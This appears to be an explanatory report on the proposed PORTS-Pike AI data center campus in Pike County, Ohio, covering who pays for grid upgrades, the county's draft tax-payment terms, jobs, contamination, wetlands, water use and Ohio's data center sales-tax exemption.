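In July 2025, the PUCO ordered AEP Ohio to adopt a special tariff, a set of prices and conditions, for new data centers larger than 25 megawatts. The order put the costs and risks of grid investment on data centers instead of households, as described in Zuckerman (2025), in *Data centers, not Ohioans, to pay grid upgrade costs*. A data center must:

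- pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity it reserves, even if it uses less;
- commit to this for up to 12 years, including up to four years in which its demand builds up;
- show that it can afford the commitment; and
- pay an exit fee if it cancels the project.

The Ohio Consumers' Counsel says in *The Cost of Your Cloud* that it had pushed for rules like these. In August 2026, the PUCO ordered AEP Ohio to impose further requirements on data centers to protect other customers (Ford, 2026, *AEP Ohio Ordered to Protect Customers From Rising Energy Costs*).

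The tariff was designed for data centers that use the grid in the usual way. SB Energy's agreement with AEP Ohio may be stricter or looser than the tariff. AEP now counts the campus as 10.4 gigawatts of contracted demand, according to Howland.

### If the campus is late, half built or abandoned

A delay would matter most if AEP finished the lines on time and the buildings or gas plants came late. If the lines cost 12 percent of the investment each year, an illustrative rate, that would be about $504 million a year, and a two-year delay would leave about $1 billion for someone to pay. The tariff covers this gap only if the minimum payments start on a fixed date. If they start when the campus begins using power, or build up slowly over four years, AEP will have to get some of the money elsewhere.

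The tariff works better if SB Energy builds only half the campus. If SB Energy reserved all 10.4 gigawatts and used 5.2, it would still pay for 8.8. But that commitment could end after 12 years, while AEP would normally recover the cost of a line over about 40. By then, about $2.9 billion of the original $4.2 billion would still be unrecovered. The half of the campus that was built might still need the lines, but SB Energy would no longer owe a minimum payment unless its own agreement ran longer.

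If SB Energy abandoned the campus before any building opened, AEP could collect the exit fee and any security it held. FERC sometimes lets a utility charge customers for reasonable spending on a line it has to abandon. AEP might also find other users for a finished line, since Ohio has plenty of demand. Nvidia's guarantee would probably help little, because no lease would have begun.

Ohio households have already helped pay for power plants that utilities built for one customer on this site, the old enrichment plant. After the government stopped buying their power, the two coal plants kept running for the utilities that owned them. They later lost money, and from 2020 to 2025 Ohio law made electricity customers across the state cover part of the losses, which came to hundreds of millions of dollars. The link to the enrichment plant is indirect, because cheap natural gas caused much of the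 losses.

### What a missed payment could cost a household

Suppose AEP finances the lines, SB Energy repays it in yearly installments, and SB Energy then goes bankrupt.

1. SB Energy stops paying the $504 million a year that the lines cost.
2. AEP uses a security deposit, assumed to equal one year of payments, to cover the first year.
3. In the second year, regulators let AEP Ohio collect the full amount from its other customers.
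4. Households bear 40 percent of it, or about $202 million.
5. Divided among 1.3 million households, that is $155 a year each, or $13 a month.

Only the $4.2 billion price comes from the companies. AEP Ohio has 1.5 million customers, but the number of households among them, their share of the cost and the deposit are assumptions. If regulators spread the same cost across all of Ohio's roughly 4.9 million households, each would pay about $41 a year. If new tenants took over the campus and paid half the yearly cost, both figures would halve.

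Five data center companies are providing $8.4 million for AEP's existing help with bills, enough for about 21,000 people, according to *Few Ohioans facing higher electric bills will benefit* (Shillcock, 2026). The household share in the example is 24 times that amount.

### Three ways the campus could raise bills

SB Energy's promise covers the first of three possible effects on other people's bills. The amounts below are illustrations, not forecasts.

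| Effect | Covered by the promise? | Possible cost to others |
|---|---|---|
| Wires | Yes, while SB Energy pays | $504 million a year if it stops |
| Generating capacity | No | $490 million a year across PJM for each 3 percent rise in price |
| Energy and gas | No | $135 million a year in Ohio for each 3 percent rise in the gas price |

Capacity is a commitment by a power plant's owner to have the plant available when demand is highest. PJM buys it at auction and generally pays every plant the price set by the last one it needs. That price rose from $29 per megawatt-day for the year beginning in June 2024 to $333, the maximum allowed, for the year beginning in June 2027. PJM bought about 134,000 megawatts for the later year, so another $10 per megawatt-day would cost customers $490 million, nearly as much as the Pike County lines cost each year.

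Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, attributed about $23 billion of the cost of three auctions in 2024 and 2025 to existing and expected data centers. It argues that large data centers should provide their own power plants and that PJM should connect them only when it can serve them reliably.

PORTS-Pike comes closer to meeting that test than most data centers, but its first 800 megawatts will probably open before any of its gas plants. Even the finished plants might not fully offset its demand, because PJM allows for breakdowns and has recently counted gas plants at roughly 60 to 80 percent of their maximum output. At 75 percent, 10.2 gigawatts of gas plants would count as less than 8 gigawatts of capacity.

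PJM has proposed that new large users bring their own power supply or risk being the first to lose power when the grid is short. The PUCO wants the rule to apply only to data centers and cryptocurrency miners, not factories (PUCO 2026). If the gas plants were late, the rule would protect households by having OpenAI lose power before they did. But a source told Canary Media that PJM can't tell a utility which customers to cut off, because that is up to the states.

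States also decide how to divide capacity costs among customers. In a letter, PJM (2026) reminded governors, including Ohio's Mike DeWine, of their promise to make data centers bear their share. A June letter published by the Ohio House (2026) urged DeWine and the PUCO to create a separate rate class for data centers, warning that all Ohioans would otherwise pay for the extra generation.

The campus would affect electricity and gas prices mainly through the gas it burns, which could equal a quarter or more of what Ohio now consumes. If that demand raised the gas price by 10 cents from an assumed $3 per million British thermal units, a home that heats with gas would pay about $8 more a year. Electricity would also cost more because gas plants often set its price, and no tariff for data centers could prevent either increase.

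The federal government's promise is broader than SB Energy's. According to MeriTalk, the Department of Energy says private money covers both generation and transmission for the project, in line with a pledge by large technology companies to pay for their own power. But two governments would own the gas plants, so "private" is not quite accurate for them.

The Ohio Consumers' Counsel, headed by Maureen Willis, has been asking utilities to show that a transmission project is needed and better than the alternatives before customers take on such risks (Miller (2026), in *Ohio Consumers’ Counsel urges stronger review of advanced transmission technologies*). In July, Ohio Consumers' Counsel (2026) asked AEP whether a proposed 1,000-megawatt customer in Kentucky had signed a binding agreement. AEP already has a contract in Pike County. The terms that matter most to other customers are how much SB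 Energy must pay before construction, how much security it must provide and how long its minimum payments last.

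## What Pike County gives and receives

Pike County had not signed an agreement with SB Energy by late November 2026. Under the county's draft terms of November 18, each data center building would be exempt from property tax for 15 years. In return, the county and its schools, townships and villages would receive $3.3 billion to $4.1 billion if SB Energy completes all 17 buildings. Only $122 million of that would be due whether or not SB Energy builds anything. By a rough estimate, the taxes on a finished campus would exceed the payments, but the county can't be sure SB Energy would build as much without the exemptions.

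### The status of the talks

Negotiations began in July, according to John Oberle of Ice Miller, the county's law firm. The commissioners approved a non-binding term sheet on November 18, the day they first saw it in full. *Finalized at 1:30 a.m., approved the same day* (Salley, 2026) reports that the lawyers had finished it at 1:30 that morning. The county's outside counsel told the meeting, "There won't be any money until we sign the definitive agreement."

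On November 24, the commissioners held a public comment session in Waverly, the county seat. Five days later, WKKJ's *Public Benefits Being Negotiated from Piketon-Area Massive Data Center Development* (2026) described the term sheet as a first draft that was still missing some numbers.

### Payments in place of property tax

SB Energy would make $120 million of early payments to replace property tax: $10 million within five business days of signing, $40 million in September 2027, $50 million in 2028 and $20 million in 2029. It would also pay about $5.41 million a year for each operating building, for 15 years:

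$120 million + (17 buildings × 15 years × $5.41 million) = $1.5 billion

The annual payments would total $92 million once every building was open, or roughly $3,400 for each of Pike County's about 27,000 residents. The county, two townships, two school districts, a career center and a regional mental health board would split the money according to current property tax rates.

The annual payment doesn't rise with inflation. If prices rose by 2.5 percent a year, the fifteenth payment would buy about 30 percent less than the first.

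### The $300 million and the sales tax guarantee

SB Energy would pay another $300 million in three equal parts, when it closes construction financing for the first, third and fifth buildings. Each payment depends on SB Energy finding lenders or, if it builds without them, giving the final order to start work, although Pike County calls the money "upfront" capital. Of each $100 million, $49 million would go to the county's general fund and $20 million to a new charity, the Pike 2040 Foundation. The rest would go to villages, school districts and townships that receive no property tax payments.

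The $300 million also depends on a new county port authority first exempting all the construction materials from sales tax. In Ohio, a port authority is a public development body that can usually arrange such an exemption by holding title to a building during construction.

Ohio can exempt data center equipment from state and local sales tax. If it exempts the campus's computers, a separate guarantee would still require SB Energy to pay $5.9 million to $8.8 million a year for each operating building, or $1.5 billion to $2.25 billion over 15 years for the full campus. At least a fifth would go to the foundation.

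This guarantee is the largest part of the package and one of the least settled. Its conditions depend on SB Energy's talks with the state. The term sheet also lists further annual payments to the foundation "for discussion purposes only," and the two sides have not agreed on them.

### If SB Energy builds only part of the campus

| Buildings completed | Property tax payments | Payments at financing | Sales tax guarantee | Total |
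|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $120 million | $0 | $0 | $120 million |
| 1 | $201 million | $100 million | $88–132 million | About $0.4 billion |
| 4 | $445 million | $200 million | $353–529 million | $1.0–1.2 billion |
| 9 | $851 million | $300 million | $794–1,191 million | $1.9–2.3 billion |
| 17 | $1,500 million | $300 million | $1,500–2,250 million | $3.3–4.1 billion |

The table's figures apply if SB Energy finances only the buildings it completes. They exclude a fund for the county's own costs, such as planning and legal work. The fund starts with $2 million at signing and can total up to $6 million.

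The existing power lines and the first gas plant could supply about four buildings. If SB Energy stopped at four, the county would receive less than a third of the full amount. Payments also start only when a building is operating, so a finished building waiting for electricity would probably bring in nothing.

### What the taxes might be worth

The property tax forgone depends mostly on how much of each building counts as real property. Much of the cooling and electrical machinery would be free of property tax even without an exemption, because Ohio generally doesn't tax business equipment. The table below uses an average construction cost of $9.3 billion per building and an illustrative annual tax of 1.25 percent of market value. It assumes the buildings keep their value for 15 years, which probably overstates the later taxes.

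| Share of cost taxed as real property | Tax per building each year | Tax on 17 buildings over 15 years | Tax minus the $1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $6 million | $1.5 billion | About $0 |
| 10% | $12 million | $3.0 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 25% | $29 million | $7.4 billion | $5.9 billion |

A share of 10 to 25 percent seems plausible, because machinery makes up most of a data center's cost. At that share, the county's side would give up $1.5 billion to $6 billion more in property tax than it received in place of that tax.

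Sales tax on computers could bring Pike County far more than the guarantee. The county's rate has been 1.5 percent, on top of the state's 5.75 percent. Filling the whole campus would take an estimated $283 billion to $378 billion of Nvidia equipment. If OpenAI replaced that equipment every five years and all of it were taxable, the county's tax would average $850 million to $1.1 billion a year, compared with $100 million to $150 million from the guarantee.

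The exemption for construction materials is smaller. If materials made up 40 percent of the $157 billion building budget, the local tax on them would be about $940 million, roughly three times the $300 million SB Energy would pay for the exemption.

These comparisons don't prove the county has negotiated badly. The land is mostly farmland and produces little tax now. Ohio gives less aid to school districts with more taxable property, and exempt buildings generally don't count, so the schools could keep their state aid as well as their share of the payments. The state, not the county, decides whether to exempt the computers.

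But the county has more bargaining power than most places that compete for a data center. SB Energy has already signed leases with OpenAI for all 17 buildings, those leases have construction deadlines, and few other sites have as much spare transmission capacity. The full package would equal only 2 to 3 percent of SB Energy's estimated construction budget. The company could probably pay more without abandoning the site.

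The exemption doesn't cover the gas plants and transmission lines, so they could add to the local tax base. The amount is uncertain, partly because a company half owned by the US government is supposed to own the plants.

### The job estimates

OpenAI expects 35,000 construction jobs over six years and 2,500 permanent ones. The county's term sheet also gives 2,500 as the company's estimate, with an average salary of about $110,000. In the spring, the U.S. Department of Energy expected 10,000 construction jobs and more than 2,000 permanent ones. By October, federal projections were for up to 30,000 construction jobs at the peak but only "more than 1,000" permanent ones, according to J News Network's *Leaders talk jobs, investment as PORTS campus takes shape in Pike County* (2026).

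For comparison, Meta expected about 500 permanent jobs and 5,000 construction workers at a Louisiana campus it first planned at around 2 gigawatts. It expected about 100 permanent jobs and a peak of 1,800 construction workers at its 1-gigawatt campus in El Paso.

| | Permanent jobs per gigawatt | Permanent jobs at 8 gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, El Paso | 100 | 800 |
| Meta, Louisiana | 250 | 2,000 |
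| PORTS-Pike | About 310 | 2,500 |

The estimate of 2,500 is therefore high but possible, especially if it includes OpenAI's technicians and contractors as well as SB Energy's staff. Those jobs would pay $275 million a year in total, and the average salary would be about twice the income of a typical household in the county.

Pike County has only about 11,000 people working or looking for work, so it couldn't supply most of the construction workers at a peak of 30,000. Most would have to commute or move in temporarily, which would raise rents and crowd roads and clinics before most of the new revenue arrived. The county saw something similar in the 1950s, when building the enrichment plant employed more than 20,000 people.

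The permanent jobs alone equal almost a quarter of the local labor force, and many require training in electrical or cooling systems. Local people will probably get more of these jobs if training starts soon. SODI, a local development group, says a recruitment center for companies at and around the old plant opened in May 2026. OpenAI has promised to prioritize local workers and publish hiring figures each year, but it has not announced a minimum share of jobs for Pike County residents.

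Ohio counties and townships can't tax income, so the local governments would gain from these salaries only indirectly, mostly through what workers spend and the homes they buy.

### The community fund and student credits

SB Energy and OpenAI have each promised $40 million for community projects, separate from the payments in the term sheet. The combined $80 million is about $3,000 per county resident. OpenAI says residents' priorities will shape how its half is spent, and lists schools, housing and health care among the possible uses.

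OpenAI is also offering about 844,000 students at Ohio colleges and technical schools $100 each in credits for Codex, its programming tool. It values the offer at up to $84 million and counts it among the project's benefits to "Pike County and Ohio residents." Very little of it will reach Pike County, because the students are spread across the state. The credits also cost OpenAI less than their face value if some go unused.

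### Private land and the contaminated federal site

In April, the Department of Energy presented the data center as a project on leased land at its old enrichment plant (U.S. Department of Energy's *Special Report Details World's Largest AI Data Center at Portsmouth Site* (2026)). But SB Energy told investors it expected to put a substantial majority of the buildings elsewhere, according to Salley. WKKJ reported that a map the county handed out in November shows only two of the 17 data centers on federal property, one of them smaller than the rest.

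The federal site covers 3,777 acres, according to Ohio University's *PORTSfuture groundwork continues to pay off with job growth* (2026). *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus* (Forster, 2026) reports that by August, SB Energy had options to buy just over 1,000 acres of private land nearby. State records describe six large buildings near Bobo Road and another computing facility along Dutch Run Road.

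Building on private land avoids many of the delays of working around a nuclear cleanup, but it also means the project will take farmland and reuse little of the contaminated property that officials originally wanted to redevelop. SB Energy's promise to pay for faster cleanup would still benefit the area.

Private land may be contaminated too. In 2019, the Scioto Valley school district closed a middle school in Piketon, a few miles from the plant, after researchers reported traces of enriched uranium there. The Department of Energy said the levels in its own air samples were far too low to threaten health. Many residents didn't trust this, and some who spoke on November 24 described land that had tested positive for contamination.

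Construction could spread contamination in two ways. Grading can spread contaminated dust if the soil is contaminated, and testing before the work starts could show whether it is. Pumping groundwater could draw solvent out from under the plant, as the Ohio EPA warned in November. SB Energy can avoid that risk by not using wells near the plumes.

### Wetlands and the fast-track process

SB Energy needs an Army Corps permit to fill streams and wetlands on the private land, which involves a review of the specific site and possible alternatives. The state must also certify that the work will meet its water quality standards. Developers usually have to restore or create wetlands to compensate for any they destroy.

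Under FAST-41, the federal fast-track permitting program, the Permitting Council sets a public timetable for all the agencies involved. The program keeps all environmental requirements but shortens the deadline for suing over a federal permit to two years. SB Energy requests help only with the private land in its *FAST-41 Initiation Notice Portsmouth Data Center*.

The same notice mentions talks with the US Fish and Wildlife Service about the northern long-eared bat, an endangered species that may live on the site. These bats roost in trees during the warmer months, so wildlife officials in Ohio generally ask developers to cut trees only between October and March. If the Corps finishes its review on January 29, 2027, as planned, SB Energy will have about two months to clear trees in the areas that need the permit. A long delay could push that work to the fall.

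State officials have approved a plan to control stormwater during construction, according to Salley. The approval allows some grading but does not replace the wetland permit.

### Filling the cooling system and running it

The sealed, air-cooled system needs most of its water for the first fill. OpenAI won't publish its expected water use until the design is final. At Project Jupiter, a similar data center campus in New Mexico, each of four buildings needs a first fill of about 2.5 million gallons and then no more than about 1,000 gallons a year, according to Oracle's *The facts about Project Jupiter water usage* (2026). At that rate, the first fill for the 17 Ohio buildings would take about 43 million gallons, or 65 Olympic swimming pools. It could take more if the buildings are larger than those in New Mexico.

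OpenAI compares the ongoing water use to that of an office building with a similar number of people. Project Jupiter (2025) uses the same comparison. If 2,500 workers each used 15 gallons a day, they would use about 14 million gallons a year, roughly as much as 125 homes.

SB Energy may fill the system more than once. Microsoft plans to replace the water in its closed-loop system in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, about every six years, according to the Daily Reporter (2026). If SB Energy did the same, refills would add an average of about 7 million gallons a year, a modest amount.

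The gas plants, which OpenAI's comparison leaves out, could use much more water than the data centers. A combined-cycle plant with cooling towers typically evaporates about 200 gallons of water per megawatt-hour. If the planned 5-gigawatt plant used such towers and ran 90 percent of the time, it would consume almost 8 billion gallons a year, more than 180 times the estimated first fill of the data centers. Air cooling would avoid most of that but make the plant more expensive and somewhat less efficient.

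### Support and objections

Supporters emphasize jobs and the long wait for a new employer. In statements published by SB Energy, US Senator Bernie Moreno called the campus a historic development after "40 years of promises," and State Senator Shane Wilkin called it the most significant in southern Ohio's modern history. At the November 18 meeting, county officials described the package as the largest of its kind in the country, though the campus is also unusually large.

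About 100 people filled a meeting room in Waverly on November 24, and WKKJ described frustration and complaints. *Do our lives not matter?* (Salley, 2026) reports that residents spoke about water, noise, letters from land buyers, and relatives who had died of cancer. Vina Colley, an activist from the Piketon area who has fought over the old plant's contamination for more than 40 years, recorded the meeting.

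Oberle told the audience that "nothing has been decided" and acknowledged that construction would cause disruption. He pointed to 25 open houses and more than 28,000 postcards as evidence of public outreach. But residents had less than a week to read the published terms before the comment session.

The people at one meeting may not represent the county, and it is unclear how many of them oppose the campus outright. An agreement could address some of their concerns, for example by limiting noise or requiring independent testing of soil and wells, but it could not help those who don't want to live beside an industrial site.

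Opposition to data centers is strong elsewhere in Ohio. In November 2026, voters approved all 21 local ballot questions that restricted or banned them (Donaldson, 2026, *Data center action one question facing Ohio lawmakers during lame duck*).

### State measures that could affect the campus

The most important state decision is whether to keep exempting data center equipment from sales tax. *Legislature could rein in data centers' sales-tax break by taxing their equipment* (Stein, 2026), published by the advocacy group Policy Matters Ohio, puts the value of these exemptions at about $2 billion in state and local tax in 2025. The Columbus Focal's *Bipartisan Ohio Bill Aims to End Data Center Tax Break* (2026) puts the cost at $1.5 billion, which probably covers only state tax, about four-fifths of the total rate in a typical county.

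By early June, Governor Mike DeWine had temporarily suspended approvals of new exemptions, though companies that already had one could keep it. In the county's term sheet, an exemption for PORTS-Pike is still something SB Energy might obtain, so the suspension could affect the campus.

Lawmakers have not settled the matter. In June, a Senate committee considered House Bill 646, which began as a plan for a commission to study data centers and grew into a set of rules for them. *Data center bill falls short* (Bryden, 2026), also published by Policy Matters Ohio, argued that the bill needed improvement. *Tax break debate stalls new Ohio data center laws. What now?* (Donaldson, 2026) reported that a last attempt to pass data center rules before the summer recess failed on June 10 because of a dispute over the tax break.

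In late November, a bipartisan Senate bill to stop new exemptions had its first hearing. The Columbus Focal says it is unlikely to pass. If lawmakers don't pass it before the legislative session ends in late December, supporters will have to reintroduce it in 2027.

Without an exemption, OpenAI or its financing company would owe about $21 billion to $27 billion in state and local sales tax on the equipment to fill the campus once, if all of it were taxable. The tax would exceed a year's rent and give OpenAI a reason to fill the buildings more slowly or buy chips for sites in other states. Pike County's share would be $4 billion to $6 billion, more than SB Energy's total offer in the draft terms. The county could gain if the state refused the exemption, as long as OpenAI still equipped most of the campus.
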